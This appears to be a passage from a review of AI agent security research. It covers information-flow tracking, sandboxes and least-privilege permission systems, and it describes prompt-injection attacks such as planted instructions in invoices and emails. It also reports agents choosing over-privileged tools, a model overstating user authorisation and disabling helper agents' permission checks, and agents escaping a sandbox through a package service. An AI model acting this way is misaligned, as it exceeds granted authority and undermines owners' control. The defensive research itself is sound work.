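Shim and colleagues then built FlowSeal, which decides outside the conversation whether the agent may share information. It keeps a list of protected records and their owners, and tracks which ones the agent has read. Code intercepts every attempt to write or share something externally. It allows messages to recipients the owner trusts and blocks messages to recipients on a blacklist. For anyone else, a separate language model compares the proposed text with the protected records and answers only "safe" or "blocked". With FlowSeal, the three new requests obtained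 between 0.5 and 2.3 percent of protected items, and none of the eight attacks in the study obtained more than 3.3 percent.

Agents completed 72.4 percent of harmless tasks with FlowSeal, 44.7 percent under the consent procedure and 75.9 percent under its simpler predecessor. The large gain in secrecy therefore reduced usefulness only slightly.

The code ensures that the check happens, but the result also depends on the separate model, which makes the difficult judgement. When Shim and colleagues replaced that model's answer with automatic approval, leakage on the shared-document request rose from 0.5 to 24.9 percent. With automatic refusal, leakage stayed low, but the agent completed no harmless tasks because the test treated every recipient as unknown and the owner never answered requests for permission. FlowSeal's confidentiality theorem has an exception for cases where the checking model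 wrongly answers "safe".

The checking model never sees Emily's messages, which makes it harder to manipulate. But it sees text that the agent wrote in response to them, so she may still be able to influence it. Shim and colleagues also warn that someone could split a secret across several messages that each look harmless.

FlowSeal did much worse when disclosure was the right outcome. In a test where the owner would consent if asked, agents with FlowSeal shared the records 32.7 percent of the time, compared with 61.0 to 85.6 percent for four other defences. They asked for consent less often, so they left many legitimate requests unfulfilled.

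Most of these experiments used DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave similar results on the shared-document request, leaking about 60 percent under the consent procedure and less than 2 percent under FlowSeal. All three are well behind the best current models, which may recognise more of these requests. In a smaller test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, leakage was 34.7 percent with a defence that only advises the agent and zero with FlowSeal. That test counted only facts that appeared word for word on a page, so it could have missed a disclosure by omission. Shim and colleagues didn't run FIDES on their attacks, so it isn't known whether its labels would have done better.

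### Tools with more power than the task needs

A breach of least privilege is easy to overlook, because an agent that uses an unnecessarily powerful tool may still do the job correctly. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) created 544 simulated scenarios to measure how often agents use such tools. Each scenario had three ordinary tools and three with much broader powers, and any of the six could complete the task. To change an employee's manager, for example, an agent could use the normal personnel system or bypass that system's checks by writing directly to the database.

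The ordinary tools sometimes returned a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a failed connection. Yang and colleagues counted a case as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool within five turns, before trying all the ordinary ones. Two AI models and then human reviewers had checked that the ordinary tools were sufficient.

Six of the 11 models made an over-privileged choice in more than 30 percent of cases. The rate was 64.9 percent for Qwen3-8B, a small model with downloadable weights, and below 10 percent for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Errors were a major trigger of these choices. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios, but turned to one after trying one ordinary tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35.

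Most models were especially likely to choose tools that gave them administrator rights or skipped a safety check. Qwen3.5-397B chose the more powerful tool in 42.4 percent of scenarios where the tool gave administrator rights and 45.7 percent where the tool skipped a safety check, but in only 13.1 percent where the tool affected more people or resources than necessary.

These rates probably understate the problem. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) point out that the measure does not count the use of a powerful tool once the agent has tried all three ordinary ones. But ordinary tools in this benchmark work on the second try, so the agent could have retried one instead. When the researchers reran the scenarios, Kimi K2.5 had an over-privileged rate of 18.0 percent by the original measure but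 used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3 percent of cases.

### Training and prompting for least privilege

Refusing a harmful task and doing a legitimate one without excess privileges seem to be separate skills. Yang and colleagues tested whether AgentAlign, an existing method for training agents to avoid harmful tool use, also makes models more careful with permissions. It cut Qwen2.5-7B's harmfulness score on a separate safety test from 41.9 to 6.7 percent, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent. For Ministral-8B, the harmfulness score fell from 67.4 to 10.5 percent, while the over-privileged rate fell only from 68.8 to 62.5 percent.

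Training aimed directly at permissions worked better. Yang and colleagues first gave models worked examples of how to compare tools and interpret temporary errors. They then used reinforcement learning to reward models for finishing with ordinary tools and penalise them most for using a powerful tool without trying an ordinary one. The over-privileged rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9 to 27.0 percent, and a smaller model that reasons before it acts reached 18.9 percent. The models kept about 96 percent or more of their earlier scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and tool use. The test scenarios were new to the models but followed the same design as the training ones, so the improvement may be smaller with real tools.

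A written instruction to follow least privilege also helped, but Yang and colleagues found that its effect weakened as errors accumulated. Parkinson and colleagues tried adding information that the model otherwise lacked. They ended each tool's description with a class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10, where 10 meant the most privilege. They tested eight models with these labels, with the instruction, with both and with neither. (A related benchmark, AuthBench, asks models to write the minimal set of permissions themselves.)

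The table shows percentages of all scenarios for the five larger models. "Early use" is the original measure of an over-privileged choice, and "safe completion" means the agent finished the task without using a powerful tool.

| Model | Early use: neither / both | Any use: neither / both | Safe completion: neither / both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 / 2.9 | 77.2 / 39.3 | 18.8 / 51.1 |
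| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.6 / 0.9 | 62.9 / 51.3 | 3.9 / 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 / 1.7 | 87.3 / 57.0 | 5.5 / 30.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 / 0.0 | 16.0 / 2.4 | 50.9 / 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 / 0.9 | 7.9 / 3.3 | 11.9 / 20.0 |

The labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. For Qwen3.5-397B, they halved early use to 19.1 percent but raised safe completion only from 18.8 to 21.5 percent. In a scenario about publishing an article, for example, the model without labels or the instruction tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools before switching. With labels and the instruction, which also advises retrying at the same level, it called the first tool again and succeeded.

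Parkinson and colleagues also ran a control in which the added note gave only a tool's typical response time. This note didn't reduce early use in any model, which confirms that the information about privilege caused the improvement. When they replaced 30 percent of the costs with random numbers, the two small models they tested kept most of the benefit. But the labels need to come from a trusted source, because an attacker could deliberately describe a dangerous tool as harmless.

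Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a low safe-completion rate for the unusual reason that it typically tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. This is a reasonable way to fail at a risky task, since the owner would lose some time but give the model no extra authority. The instruction alone raised its safe-completion rate to 30.0 percent, more than the combination did.

A newer model can be harder to hijack and still exceed its permissions. A review of Anthropic's September 2026 system card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, reports better resistance to indirect prompt injection. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around broken permission checks to finish tasks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In fewer than 0.01 percent of cases, Mythos 5.1 started helper agents with their permission checks turned off. The review lists a readiness to accept unverifiable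 claims of authorisation as a relative weakness, and this readiness also puts confidentiality at risk.

### Where the guarantee should rest

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that a model should never be the only barrier. Everyday language is ambiguous, so a model's interpretation of it is a poor basis for authorisation. A model's behaviour can also change from one run to the next, or when an attacker changes the input. The paper conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past a model's own attempts to separate instructions from data.

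The best evidence for this position is that all 12 defences Nasr and colleagues attacked failed, and that outside policies succeeded in Zhou and colleagues' worst-case test. The conjecture remains unproved, and Nasr and colleagues tested published defences rather than the latest models.

The main argument for relying more on training is that failure rates have fallen quickly. The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in browsers, but it also noted that OpenAI had admitted the previous December that nobody may ever fully solve the problem. Even some designers of outside controls now leave part of the defense to the model. Shim and colleagues excluded prompt injection from FlowSeal's aims partly because OpenAI had reported six times fewer such failures for GPT-5.6 Sol than for a model it had deployed four months earlier.

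*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) recommends combining fixed rules outside the model with defences that use a model's judgement. A rule might block any purchase above $500 and require the user's approval for those between $100 and $500. Such limits are predictable and easy to test, but a simple rule can't be used to distinguish emailing a summary the user wanted from stealing a document's contents. For such cases, Díaz and colleagues recommend training the main model on attacks and using smaller models to look for signs of manipulation, though they accept that neither method is guaranteed to work. FlowSeal's results support combining rules with a model's judgement, since it needed both its code and its checking model.

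Outside controls may also become less reliable as models improve, because a more capable agent is better able to find gaps in its confinement. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, agents used a package-download service to reach the internet. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that this was a failure to check every route and doesn't discredit confinement itself. That is a fair defence of the principle, but it doesn't help a company that can't be sure it has found every route. A model that has learned not to look for gaps would give that company some protection, though nobody could prove how much.

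*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also accepts using models to plan and interpret language, provided that something independent of the model authorises each protected action, so the disagreement is only partial. On present evidence, this arrangement is better wherever someone can state the limit precisely. In the engineer's errand, a rule outside the model should fix the partner's address, since the rule is very easy to add and even a low failure rate is too high for a confidential design. The accuracy of the comparison still depends on how well the developer trained the model.

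## Experiments that track information flow outside the model

A rule that fixes the partner's address works the same way whatever the assistant has read, but many other limits depend on what happened earlier. For example, fetching a web page is usually harmless, but not if the request contains a line from the confidential design. To enforce such a limit, the harness has to track where information has gone. FIDES did this for tools with one known effect, such as sending an email. Researchers have since extended the approach to agents that reuse earlier results, run shell commands or work in a web browser. Hardly any attacks succeeded in their tests, but the agents left some tasks unfinished and asked the user extra questions, mostly when they had to act on something a stranger had written.

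### A complete plan before any tool runs

An agent that stores its results gives an attacker more time. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, illustrate this with an invoice. On Monday, a user asks an agent to fetch an invoice from Acme and keep the details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and a planted instruction. Nothing happens that day. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed on Monday. If the planner reads the stored invoice, it may obey the instruction. Even if it doesn't, a sensible plan will send the money to the attacker's account.

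In SPA, the planner runs once per request, before any tool runs. It writes the whole plan in a small language with six kinds of step: load a stored result, call a tool, query a quarantined model, show something to the user, branch on a condition, and repeat steps for each item in a list. One program checks the plan, and another runs it exactly as written. If the plan fails the check, the request fails. SPA doesn't let the planner try again, because a planner given the reason for the failure could keep adjusting an unsafe plan until it passed.

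The checker goes through the plan in order and works out a secrecy label and a trust label for every value. The labels on a tool call combine those of all its inputs with those of any condition that decides whether the call runs. Each tool has a secrecy ceiling and a trust floor, and a call passes only if

secrecy(call) ≤ ceiling(tool) and trust(call) ≥ floor(tool)

Including the condition handles Denning's implicit flows. If a plan sends a message only when a secret file contains a certain word, the message counts as secret regardless of its content. Denning could find such flows because source code shows every branch, including those that never run. A complete plan can be inspected in the same way, whereas an ordinary agent loop has nothing similar to inspect.

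SPA stores each result in three parts: the value, its labels and a short description. Later planners see only the description, which the earlier planner wrote before any tool had run, so it cannot contain an attacker's text. When Tuesday's plan loads the invoice, the value comes back with its untrusted label. The planted instruction never reaches the planner, and the checker won't pass the account number to a payment tool that requires trusted input. The checker would also block the account number from a genuine invoice, because the label records only where the number came from.

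Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo and on their extension, AgentDojo-MQ, which splits each of the 97 tasks into two to five successive requests. With the flow checks on, attacks succeeded in 0.0 percent of runs on AgentDojo and 0.2 percent on AgentDojo-MQ. The 0.2 percent is about two runs, and AgentDojo scored two runs as successful attacks even though SPA had rejected their plans. Task completion without an attack fell from 53.0 to 29.0 percent on AgentDojo and from 62.5 to 35.3 percent on AgentDojo-MQ.

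Attack success was only 0.4 and 0.3 percent before the flow checks were turned on. On AgentDojo, the checks stopped four attacks in 949 and lowered completion by 24 percentage points. These results probably understate the checks' value. Keeping planted text away from the planner already defeats most attacks that work by giving instructions. It does not stop attacks that supply a false account number, but AgentDojo's standard attack rarely tries this. Girrens and Wang say it is also a weak test of delayed attacks. When they let later planners read the stored values directly, attack success on the extension rose only to 0.6 percent.

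Most of the lost tasks failed on integrity. About 53 percent of the AgentDojo runs stopped at the flow check, typically because the plan passed an untrusted tool result to a tool with a higher trust floor. Legitimate plans do this too, because a lot of office work consists of reading a message and acting on it. In SPA, one untrusted argument blocks the call, even if it is only the body of a message, and one blocked call rejects the whole plan. SPA also requires both the secrecy and the trust condition to hold, whereas Costa and colleagues let most messages out of FIDES if either did. Girrens and Wang suggest separate trust requirements for each argument, or an explicit check that raises a value's trust label. For the invoice, such a check could compare the account number with the company's own record of the supplier.

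Committing to a plan early can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. The agent that Zhou and colleagues built writes short programs in Haskell, a typed language, and a type checker rejects any program that breaks the policy. The agent can read some data before writing its next program. With policies on, it completed about twice as many AgentDojo Slack tasks as CaMeL, an earlier system that writes its program before reading anything. In the worst-case test, the policies still reduced the number of completed tasks from between 494 and 558 out of 735, depending on the model, to between 294 and 351.

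SPA has an optional mode that also hides the tools' descriptions from the planner, as a defence against tool poisoning. The planner specifies hypothetical tools, and SPA then looks for real ones that match. About three-quarters of the runs failed at the matching stage, and the completion rate on AgentDojo was 14.1 percent even without flow checks.

### Labels for shell commands

Many agents have a shell tool, which runs any command the model writes. The effects of an email tool are known in advance, but a harness can't predict what a shell command will do. A single line can download a script from a website and run it, and the script can read or change files or contact other sites. FlowSh, the shell described by Kim and colleagues, therefore labels each command based on what it actually does.

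Each command runs in a sandbox. A monitor in the operating system's kernel records every file that the command opens, including those opened by programs it starts. Opening a file counts as reading all of it. If the records arrive too quickly, FlowSh pauses the command to catch up, and if it still loses one, it assumes the command may have read anything. All network traffic goes through a proxy outside the sandbox, which adds a website's label before any data from that site arrives. The command's label is then the join

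ℓ(command) = ℓ(context) ⊔ ℓ(arguments) ⊔ ℓ(files opened) ⊔ ℓ(sites contacted)

FlowSh can delay checking file changes because it can discard them. The command writes to a temporary layer on top of the real files, and only that command can see its changes there. When the command ends, FlowSh checks the command's final label against the policy for each changed file. For instance, the policy might let a command that has read untrusted data write in the project folder but not change a Git hook, a script that will run automatically later. If the policy allows every change, FlowSh applies them all. Otherwise, it asks the user to accept or reject the whole set, because applying only some of the changes could leave the files inconsistent. For example, a command might rename a file and update the name in a protected settings file. Applying only the rename would leave the settings pointing to a file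 that no longer exists.

Network requests can't be handled the same way, because data can't be recalled once a server has received it. The proxy therefore checks each request before forwarding it, based on everything the command has read so far. It first pauses the command and processes any queued file records, since the command could otherwise read a secret and send it before the monitor had processed the record of that read. The proxy also checks requests that only fetch a page, because the address can carry data. If the policy forbids a request, the command gets an error and continues running. The agent can then ask the user to allow that site for one later command.

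FlowSh stores its labels in each file's filesystem metadata, so they last between sessions. Renaming a file doesn't remove its label, and commands can't change the label. Kim and colleagues compare FlowSh with two other recent monitors for agents, Tether and ActPlane, and note that neither monitor's paper describes how file labels survive a restart or how a user can approve an exception.

### Flow tracking against static sandboxes

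The usual alternative to tracking information flow is a static sandbox, a simple form of least privilege with fixed lists of permitted files and sites. It has trouble with actions that are safe only at certain times. For example, allowing a public website lets a command send secrets there, but blocking it prevents the agent from reading the site even when it holds no secrets.

Kim and colleagues compared FlowSh with three such sandboxes and with naive flow tracking, which treated all shell output as secret and untrusted. The lax sandbox allowed everything. The standard one, based on settings from Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, allowed writing in the working folders and access to commonly used sites. The strict one blocked file changes and allowed access only to sites that distribute software packages. All of them used GPT-6.2 Sol and ran each task three times. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench,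 a public collection of 89 command-line tasks, and from a set of 17 "knowledge tasks" that the researchers wrote, such as planning a week from chat messages and a calendar. The researchers also included 19 attack cases, in which the attacker fully controlled the model's output once the planted text reached the model.

In one setting, an ideal approver allowed every legitimate action and refused every action that resulted from an attack. The other setting had no approver. The table gives the results for the knowledge tasks and attack cases.

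| Defence | Completion, ideal approver | Approvals per completed task | Completion, no approver | Attack success, no approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 100% |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 7.7% |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 47.1% | 0% |
| Naive flow tracking | 60.8% | 1.8 | 35.3% | 0% |
| FlowSh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 0% |

With the ideal approver, FlowSh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task than the lax sandbox, and its completion rate was 7.9 points lower. On Terminal-Bench, it needed 22.5 times fewer, and its completion rate was 9.7 points lower. Most users would see a smaller reduction in approvals than these factors suggest, because a lax sandbox normally doesn't request any. The researchers added a request for every action that the sandbox couldn't guarantee to be safe, so the comparison is with the number of requests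 a user would have to answer to get the same protection without flow tracking.

Without an approver, FlowSh completed more tasks than any other defence that stopped every attack. The standard sandbox completed more than FlowSh, with 76.5 percent of knowledge tasks against 58.8 percent, and 64.8 percent of Terminal-Bench against 61.8 percent. Only one attack case got past the sandbox, in all three runs, by writing a settings file that makes a code editor run commands later. An owner who accepts some known gaps might reasonably choose a good static sandbox for an agent that runs unattended. The gaps matter more for confidential data, because the sandbox's list of permitted sites is the only thing that stops a leak.

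Without an approver, FlowSh completed all 24 knowledge-task runs in which the data was entirely trusted or entirely public, but only 6 of the 27 that combined untrusted and confidential data, as the engineer's errand does. With the ideal approver, it completed 21 of those 27, at about 2.5 approvals each. In 39 of 45 attack runs, the first action for which FlowSh requested approval was the attack itself.

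Tasks took 17 to 34 percent longer with FlowSh than with the lax sandbox. FlowSh also stops everything a command has started once the command ends, so an agent can't leave a server running in the background. This restriction caused 21 of the 86 failures on Terminal-Bench. Some labels are coarser than necessary. Everything from GitHub gets the same label, whoever wrote it, and if a command opens a secret, even the files it wrote beforehand are labelled secret.

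### Recovering from a blocked step

A refused call can leave an agent stuck. Its labels only get stricter as it reads, so Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, prove that no further reading can clear a block caused by a label. When their system, APPA, refuses a call, it searches a finite set of permitted remedies and tells the agent which of them would work:

- **Complete a missing step**, such as a review that must come before a payment.
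- **Get a ruling** from a person, fixed rule or second model that the company has authorised in advance.
- **Transform the data** with an approved program, for example one that removes names.
- **Read in a branch**, a disposable copy of the conversation.

A ruling covers one exact call. It doesn't loosen any label, and the agent can't reuse it, which avoids the problem that Saltzer and Schroeder saw in remembered approvals.

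An agent can use a temporary branch of its conversation to read untrusted data. Suppose a support agent has to read a public bug report and then update an internal database. If it read the report directly, the untrusted label would block the update. Instead, the agent specifies a form with a ticket number, a severity from a fixed list and a component from another list. The branch reads the report, fills in the form and is discarded, and only the form returns to the main conversation. The branch starts with the main conversation's labels, because a secret could otherwise escape through a copy with a clean label.

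The form limits what an attacker can express, but its answers can still be false. A planted sentence could get a trivial bug marked as critical, and the company has to decide whether to treat the completed form as trusted. FIDES offers similar restricted answers, but its experiments didn't use them, so APPA's results are some of the first evidence that the idea is useful.

APPA also checks each call twice. Before the call, it works out the label the agent would have afterwards. A check on the agent's current label would allow a call to a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single step, because the agent hasn't read anything secret when it makes the call. After the call, APPA checks the actual result before the model sees it, in case the tool returned something it hadn't declared.

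Kravchenko and colleagues ran APPA with three models on two benchmarks. It completed 64.2 to 76.7 percent of episodes on AgentThreatBench, which has 24 tasks, and 87 to 91 percent on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 longer office scenarios. No attack succeeded in the 1,320 episodes that APPA protected. When the researchers left the policies open, attacks succeeded in 30.0 to 39.5 percent of Bench-Corp episodes. Most of APPA's task completion depended on its recovery features. With GPT-5.6 Luna, completion on Bench-Corp fell from 88 percent to 56.5 percent without branches and to 35.0 percent without the suggested remedies, though no attack succeeded in either case.

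The comparison with FIDES is much less informative. Two versions of FIDES completed 36 to 46 percent of Bench-Corp tasks, and 26 to 35 percent of attacks against them succeeded. But Bench-Corp tests rules about exact recipients, the order of steps and actions that may happen only once, and the researchers hadn't given FIDES policies for these. On AgentThreatBench, one FIDES version completed 72.5 percent of tasks, against 64.2 percent for APPA with DeepSeek V4 Flash under ordinary prompts, and let through 0.8 percent of attacks.

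### More precise labels from website owners

All these systems fail some tasks because their labels are stricter than necessary. One remedy is to get finer labels from somebody who knows what the data is. A shop's web page may contain a price set by the shop, a review by a stranger and the last digits of the customer's card. If the whole page had a single label, the system would have to treat either the review as trusted or the price as untrusted, and only the shop reliably knows which part is which.

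*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore asks website owners to mark the elements of their pages as trusted or untrusted and to list who may read them. The user keeps a list of sites whose labels the system should believe. As in FIDES, the agent sees variables in place of untrusted or private text until it asks to reveal them. SPIDES also restricts clicks, because the same click tool can follow a link or delete an account. It assumes that any click, page visit or form submission on a listed site may use the user's account, so it allows these only if no untrusted text has influenced them. On other sites, where it assumes the user has no account, it applies the looser "either" policy. The user can approve exceptions.

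The researchers built 28 linked websites, with 56 tasks and 56 attacks, and gave the attacker full control of any model that read planted text. With SPIDES, no attacks succeeded on any of five models, and the agents completed 67.1 to 86.1 percent of tasks, with 1.84 approval requests per completed task. SOPGuard, which asks the user before data moves from one site to another, needed only 0.22 approvals, but 53.2 to 73.2 percent of attacks succeeded. Many attacks stay within one site. For example, an agent can leak private account details by posting them there as a public comment.

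The Zverev team created and labelled the test sites, and real sites don't yet provide such labels. The user's list can also be wrong. If it leaves out the user's bank, SPIDES treats the account balance as public and a transfer as an ordinary click. If it includes a dishonest site, the site's owner can label an attack as trusted.

*Prismata* (2026) describes a layer between the browser and the agent that does its own labelling. The layer removes elements whose source the task's policy doesn't allow, makes others unclickable, and repeats the process after every action. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a sandbox that limits an agent's authority in the browser. Zverev and colleagues point out that CELLMATE blocks requests outside the task but doesn't track what influenced the permitted ones. If the task is to buy a laptop, for example, a planted review could still affect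 which one the agent buys.

### Labels estimated from inside the model

The other remedy is to estimate which inputs a model actually used. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier parts of its text. The paper proves that a small change in one passage can affect the output only through attention to that passage, so if no attention leads from a document to the output, the document had no such influence.

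A model gives at least some attention to every input. Xu and colleagues prove that a passage can decide the output with very little attention or receive a lot without being used, so no fixed cut-off on attention can separate the inputs that matter from those that don't. Their tool, Sightline, learns from labelled examples what attention looks like when a model uses an input. It then sets a threshold on further examples so that, on average, it misses no more than a chosen share of real influences.

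Sightline avoids the weaknesses of two older kinds of method. The first kind removes an input and checks whether the output changes, which fails if the same information appears elsewhere in the prompt. With two extra copies of a value in the prompt, this method scored between 54 and 69 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, while Sightline scored at least 99. The second kind measures how sensitive the output is to small changes, which fails when the model is almost certain of its answer because small changes then have hardly any effect.

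Sightline takes only 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per model call. It can't read the attention of a closed commercial model, but it can run the same text through an open model and use that model's attention instead. When Xu and colleagues treated each of their four open models as closed, the substitute's attention worked about as well as the model's own.

The agent test used 120 tool calls that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had made on AgentDojo while under attack. Sightline removed 50.0 percent of the label creep, meaning the labels from inputs that hadn't influenced the call, while the next-best method removed 38.3 percent. Averaged over episodes, Sightline missed 3.9 percent of the real influences, within the researchers' 5 percent limit. A FIDES-style policy using Sightline's labels still blocked all 34 calls that carried out an attack.

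The proofs behind FIDES no longer hold after this change, because they require every label to be at least as strict as it should be. The remaining claim is only about averages, and it assumes that the agent's work resembles the examples used to set the threshold. Small miss rates add up over a long task. If each of 100 influences had an independent 1 percent chance of being missed, the chance of at least one miss would be about 63 percent.

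Most misses would do no harm, since nobody is exploiting them. But an attacker can look for text that steers the model while attracting little attention, and the researchers proved that such text can exist. The attacks in the test targeted the agent, not Sightline. Even if they had targeted Sightline, blocking 34 calls out of 34 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

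An estimated label is therefore better for reducing interruptions than for authorising irreversible actions. A harness could use Sightline to decide whether a routine message needs approval, but rely on the strict label for payments or for an email that contains the confidential design.

### Comparing the results

| System and test | Completion | Attack success | Approvals per completed task | Attacker |
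|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPA, AgentDojo | 29.0% | 0.0% | 0 | Standard planted texts |
| SPA, AgentDojo-MQ | 35.3% | 0.2% | 0 | Standard planted texts |
| FlowSh, knowledge tasks, ideal approver | 88.2% | 0% | 1.2 | Controls the model |
| FlowSh, knowledge tasks, no approver | 58.8% | 0% | 0 | Controls the model |
| FlowSh, Terminal-Bench, ideal approver | 67.8% | – | 0.4 | None |
| FlowSh, Terminal-Bench, no approver | 61.8% | – | 0 | None |
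| APPA, AgentThreatBench | 64.2–76.7% | 0% | – | Planted texts |
| APPA, Bench-Corp | 87–91% | 0% | – | Planted texts |
| SPIDES, 28 test websites | 67.1–86.1% | 0% | 1.84 | Controls the model |

These rows can't be used to rank the systems, because the tasks, models and attackers all differ. SPA ran on gpt-5.4-nano, a small model that completed only 53.0 percent of AgentDojo even without flow checks, while FlowSh and SPIDES used much stronger models. APPA's completion figures come from episodes that contained attacks, and the others from tasks without them. In half of APPA's episodes, the prompt also encouraged the model to follow instructions it found in the data. It is fairer to compare each system's task completion with that of the same agent without flow tracking. SPA lost 24 and 27 points. FlowSh lost 8 and 10 with an ideal approver, but with no approver it lost 35 on the knowledge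 tasks and 16 on Terminal-Bench. So for unattended work that mixes secrets with untrusted text, FlowSh loses at least as much task completion as SPA.

When the attacker controls the model, zero successful attacks is good evidence that the enforcement code works, because the model's own resistance can't have helped. When the attacker uses planted texts instead, the model's resistance may explain part of the result. Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out partly for this reason.

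None of these benchmarks tests whether the labels would be right in ordinary use, because the researchers labelled data they had prepared themselves. A company would have to label its own files, tools and websites, and a wrong label could let an attack through without any sign of a violation. The approvers in the FlowSh and SPIDES tests never made a mistake, so the tests measured how many decisions a person would face but not how well they would make them. The test sets are also small. FlowSh's 17 knowledge tasks and Bench-Corp's 20 scenarios can reveal large differences between defences, but they can't cover the variety of work people give agents.

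The tests provide little evidence about leaks that happen without an attacker, such as an email sent to the wrong address. The "either" policy allows such an email if the agent has read only trusted data. Kim and colleagues note that removing this exception would catch such mistakes but lead to more approvals or fewer completed tasks, though they didn't measure how many.

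## Experiments that narrow an agent's permissions

Narrower permissions would prevent some of the mistakes that the "either" policy allows. If the engineer's assistant may write only to the partner, an email to a wrong address fails, whether the address came from an attacker or a slip, and nobody has to label data first. But it is hard to decide which permissions a task needs. Researchers have given that decision to language models, optimisation programs, tool developers and web services, and it matters a great deal whether a stranger's text can influence it.

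### Five ways to narrow one mail tool

Developers can limit an agent's privileges at several levels. Suppose the agent has a mail tool that can search, send and delete email.

| Level | Broad permission | Narrow permission for the errand |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | The assistant always sees search, send and delete | It never sees delete |
| Current need | It can send at any step | It can send only after it has finished the comparison |
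| Arguments | Any number of messages to anyone | One message to the partner's address |
| Returned data | A search for the partner returns whole messages | The search returns only the partner's address |
| Inherited authority | A helper agent that checks the figures gets the same mail account | The helper gets no mail tool |

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents, and found that they control which tools are available to an agent but don't authorise each call by default.

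This is a serious gap because the call a user wants and the call an attacker wants often use the same tool. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AgentDojo's bank. The user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent, which requires changing scheduled payment 7 to 1,200. An instruction planted in the notice tells the agent to change scheduled payment 6 so that the money goes to the attacker. A rule based only on the tool's name has to allow both calls or refuse both.

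Less research has addressed the amount of data that passes between agents and their tools. *ToolMinimize* (2026) rewrites outgoing tool calls to remove personal details that the tool doesn't need. Its 90 test scenarios used fixed alterations to imitate four language models, so they can't show how often real models share too much.

### Progent's rules for each call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, which they revised in May 2026, check the name and arguments of every tool call against a list of rules. In their notation, a rule for the errand could be:

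`allow send_email when { to = "partner@example.com" }, fallback return "Recipient not allowed"`

Rules can also forbid calls, and these rules take priority over those that allow calls. If no rule matches, Progent blocks the call. This check doesn't use a language model. The fallback for a blocked call can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message so that the agent can try something else.

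A language model writes the rules, however. It first reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, neither of which the attacker can alter in this setting, but these often provide too little information. In the paper's main example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice, so the first policy allows only a search for that email. The list requires reading recent mail and posting a summary on Slack, so the policy has to allow those actions too. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker.

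Progent handles this by comparing the old and new policies. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. An updated policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A solver, a program that decides logical formulas, checks this for every possible set of arguments. Limiting Slack messages to the user's own account passes, but adding the mail tool fails and so needs approval, even if the planted instruction has fooled the model that writes the policies. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (March 2026) had warned that hostile tool results might cause Progent's updates to relax its restrictions. The solver in the revised version prevents this from happening without approval.

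But the solver can't distinguish a legitimate expansion from a malicious one. Alice's to-do list and the attacker's instruction both arrive by email and both require more tools, so the security of the update depends on whoever approves it. An attacker can also use planted text to exploit an update that narrows permissions. If the policy allows Slack messages to anyone, an update that allows them only to the attacker passes the test, because it removes permissions and adds none.

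Without a defence, attacks on an agent running GPT-4o succeeded 39.9 percent of the time on AgentDojo and 70.3 percent on Agent Security Bench, another set of simulated attacks. Progent reduced these rates to 1.0 and 3.9 percent, with similar task completion. Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in these tests to simulate a careless user, so the results provide little evidence about the solver's guarantee. With the first policy fixed for the whole task, the AgentDojo rate was 2.5 percent, so most of the protection came from a policy that a model had written before the agent read anything written by a stranger. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

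Shi and colleagues also tried attacks aimed at the updates, such as an instruction to allow all tools. These raised the attack success rate only slightly, even with automatic approval, so the model that wrote the policies must have resisted most of them. On Agent Security Bench, most of the remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Handwritten rules stopped all of these attacks, but someone had to know which tools to trust.

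### Permissions from a plan or a request

Most web services can already limit outside software. Under OAuth, the usual standard, a user gives an app a token with one or more scopes, such as "read mail" or "send mail". In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) use these scopes to limit agents. They object to hand-written policies because these require security expertise, and to using a language model to confine the agent because that gives no rigorous guarantee.

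MiniScope works out which permission scopes would cover an agent's proposed plan. Some scopes include others, as full access to a mailbox includes permission to read it. MiniScope then uses an integer program to choose the combination of scopes with the lowest total of assigned weights. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes how MiniScope passes on the agent's requests, so the agent never holds a reusable credential.

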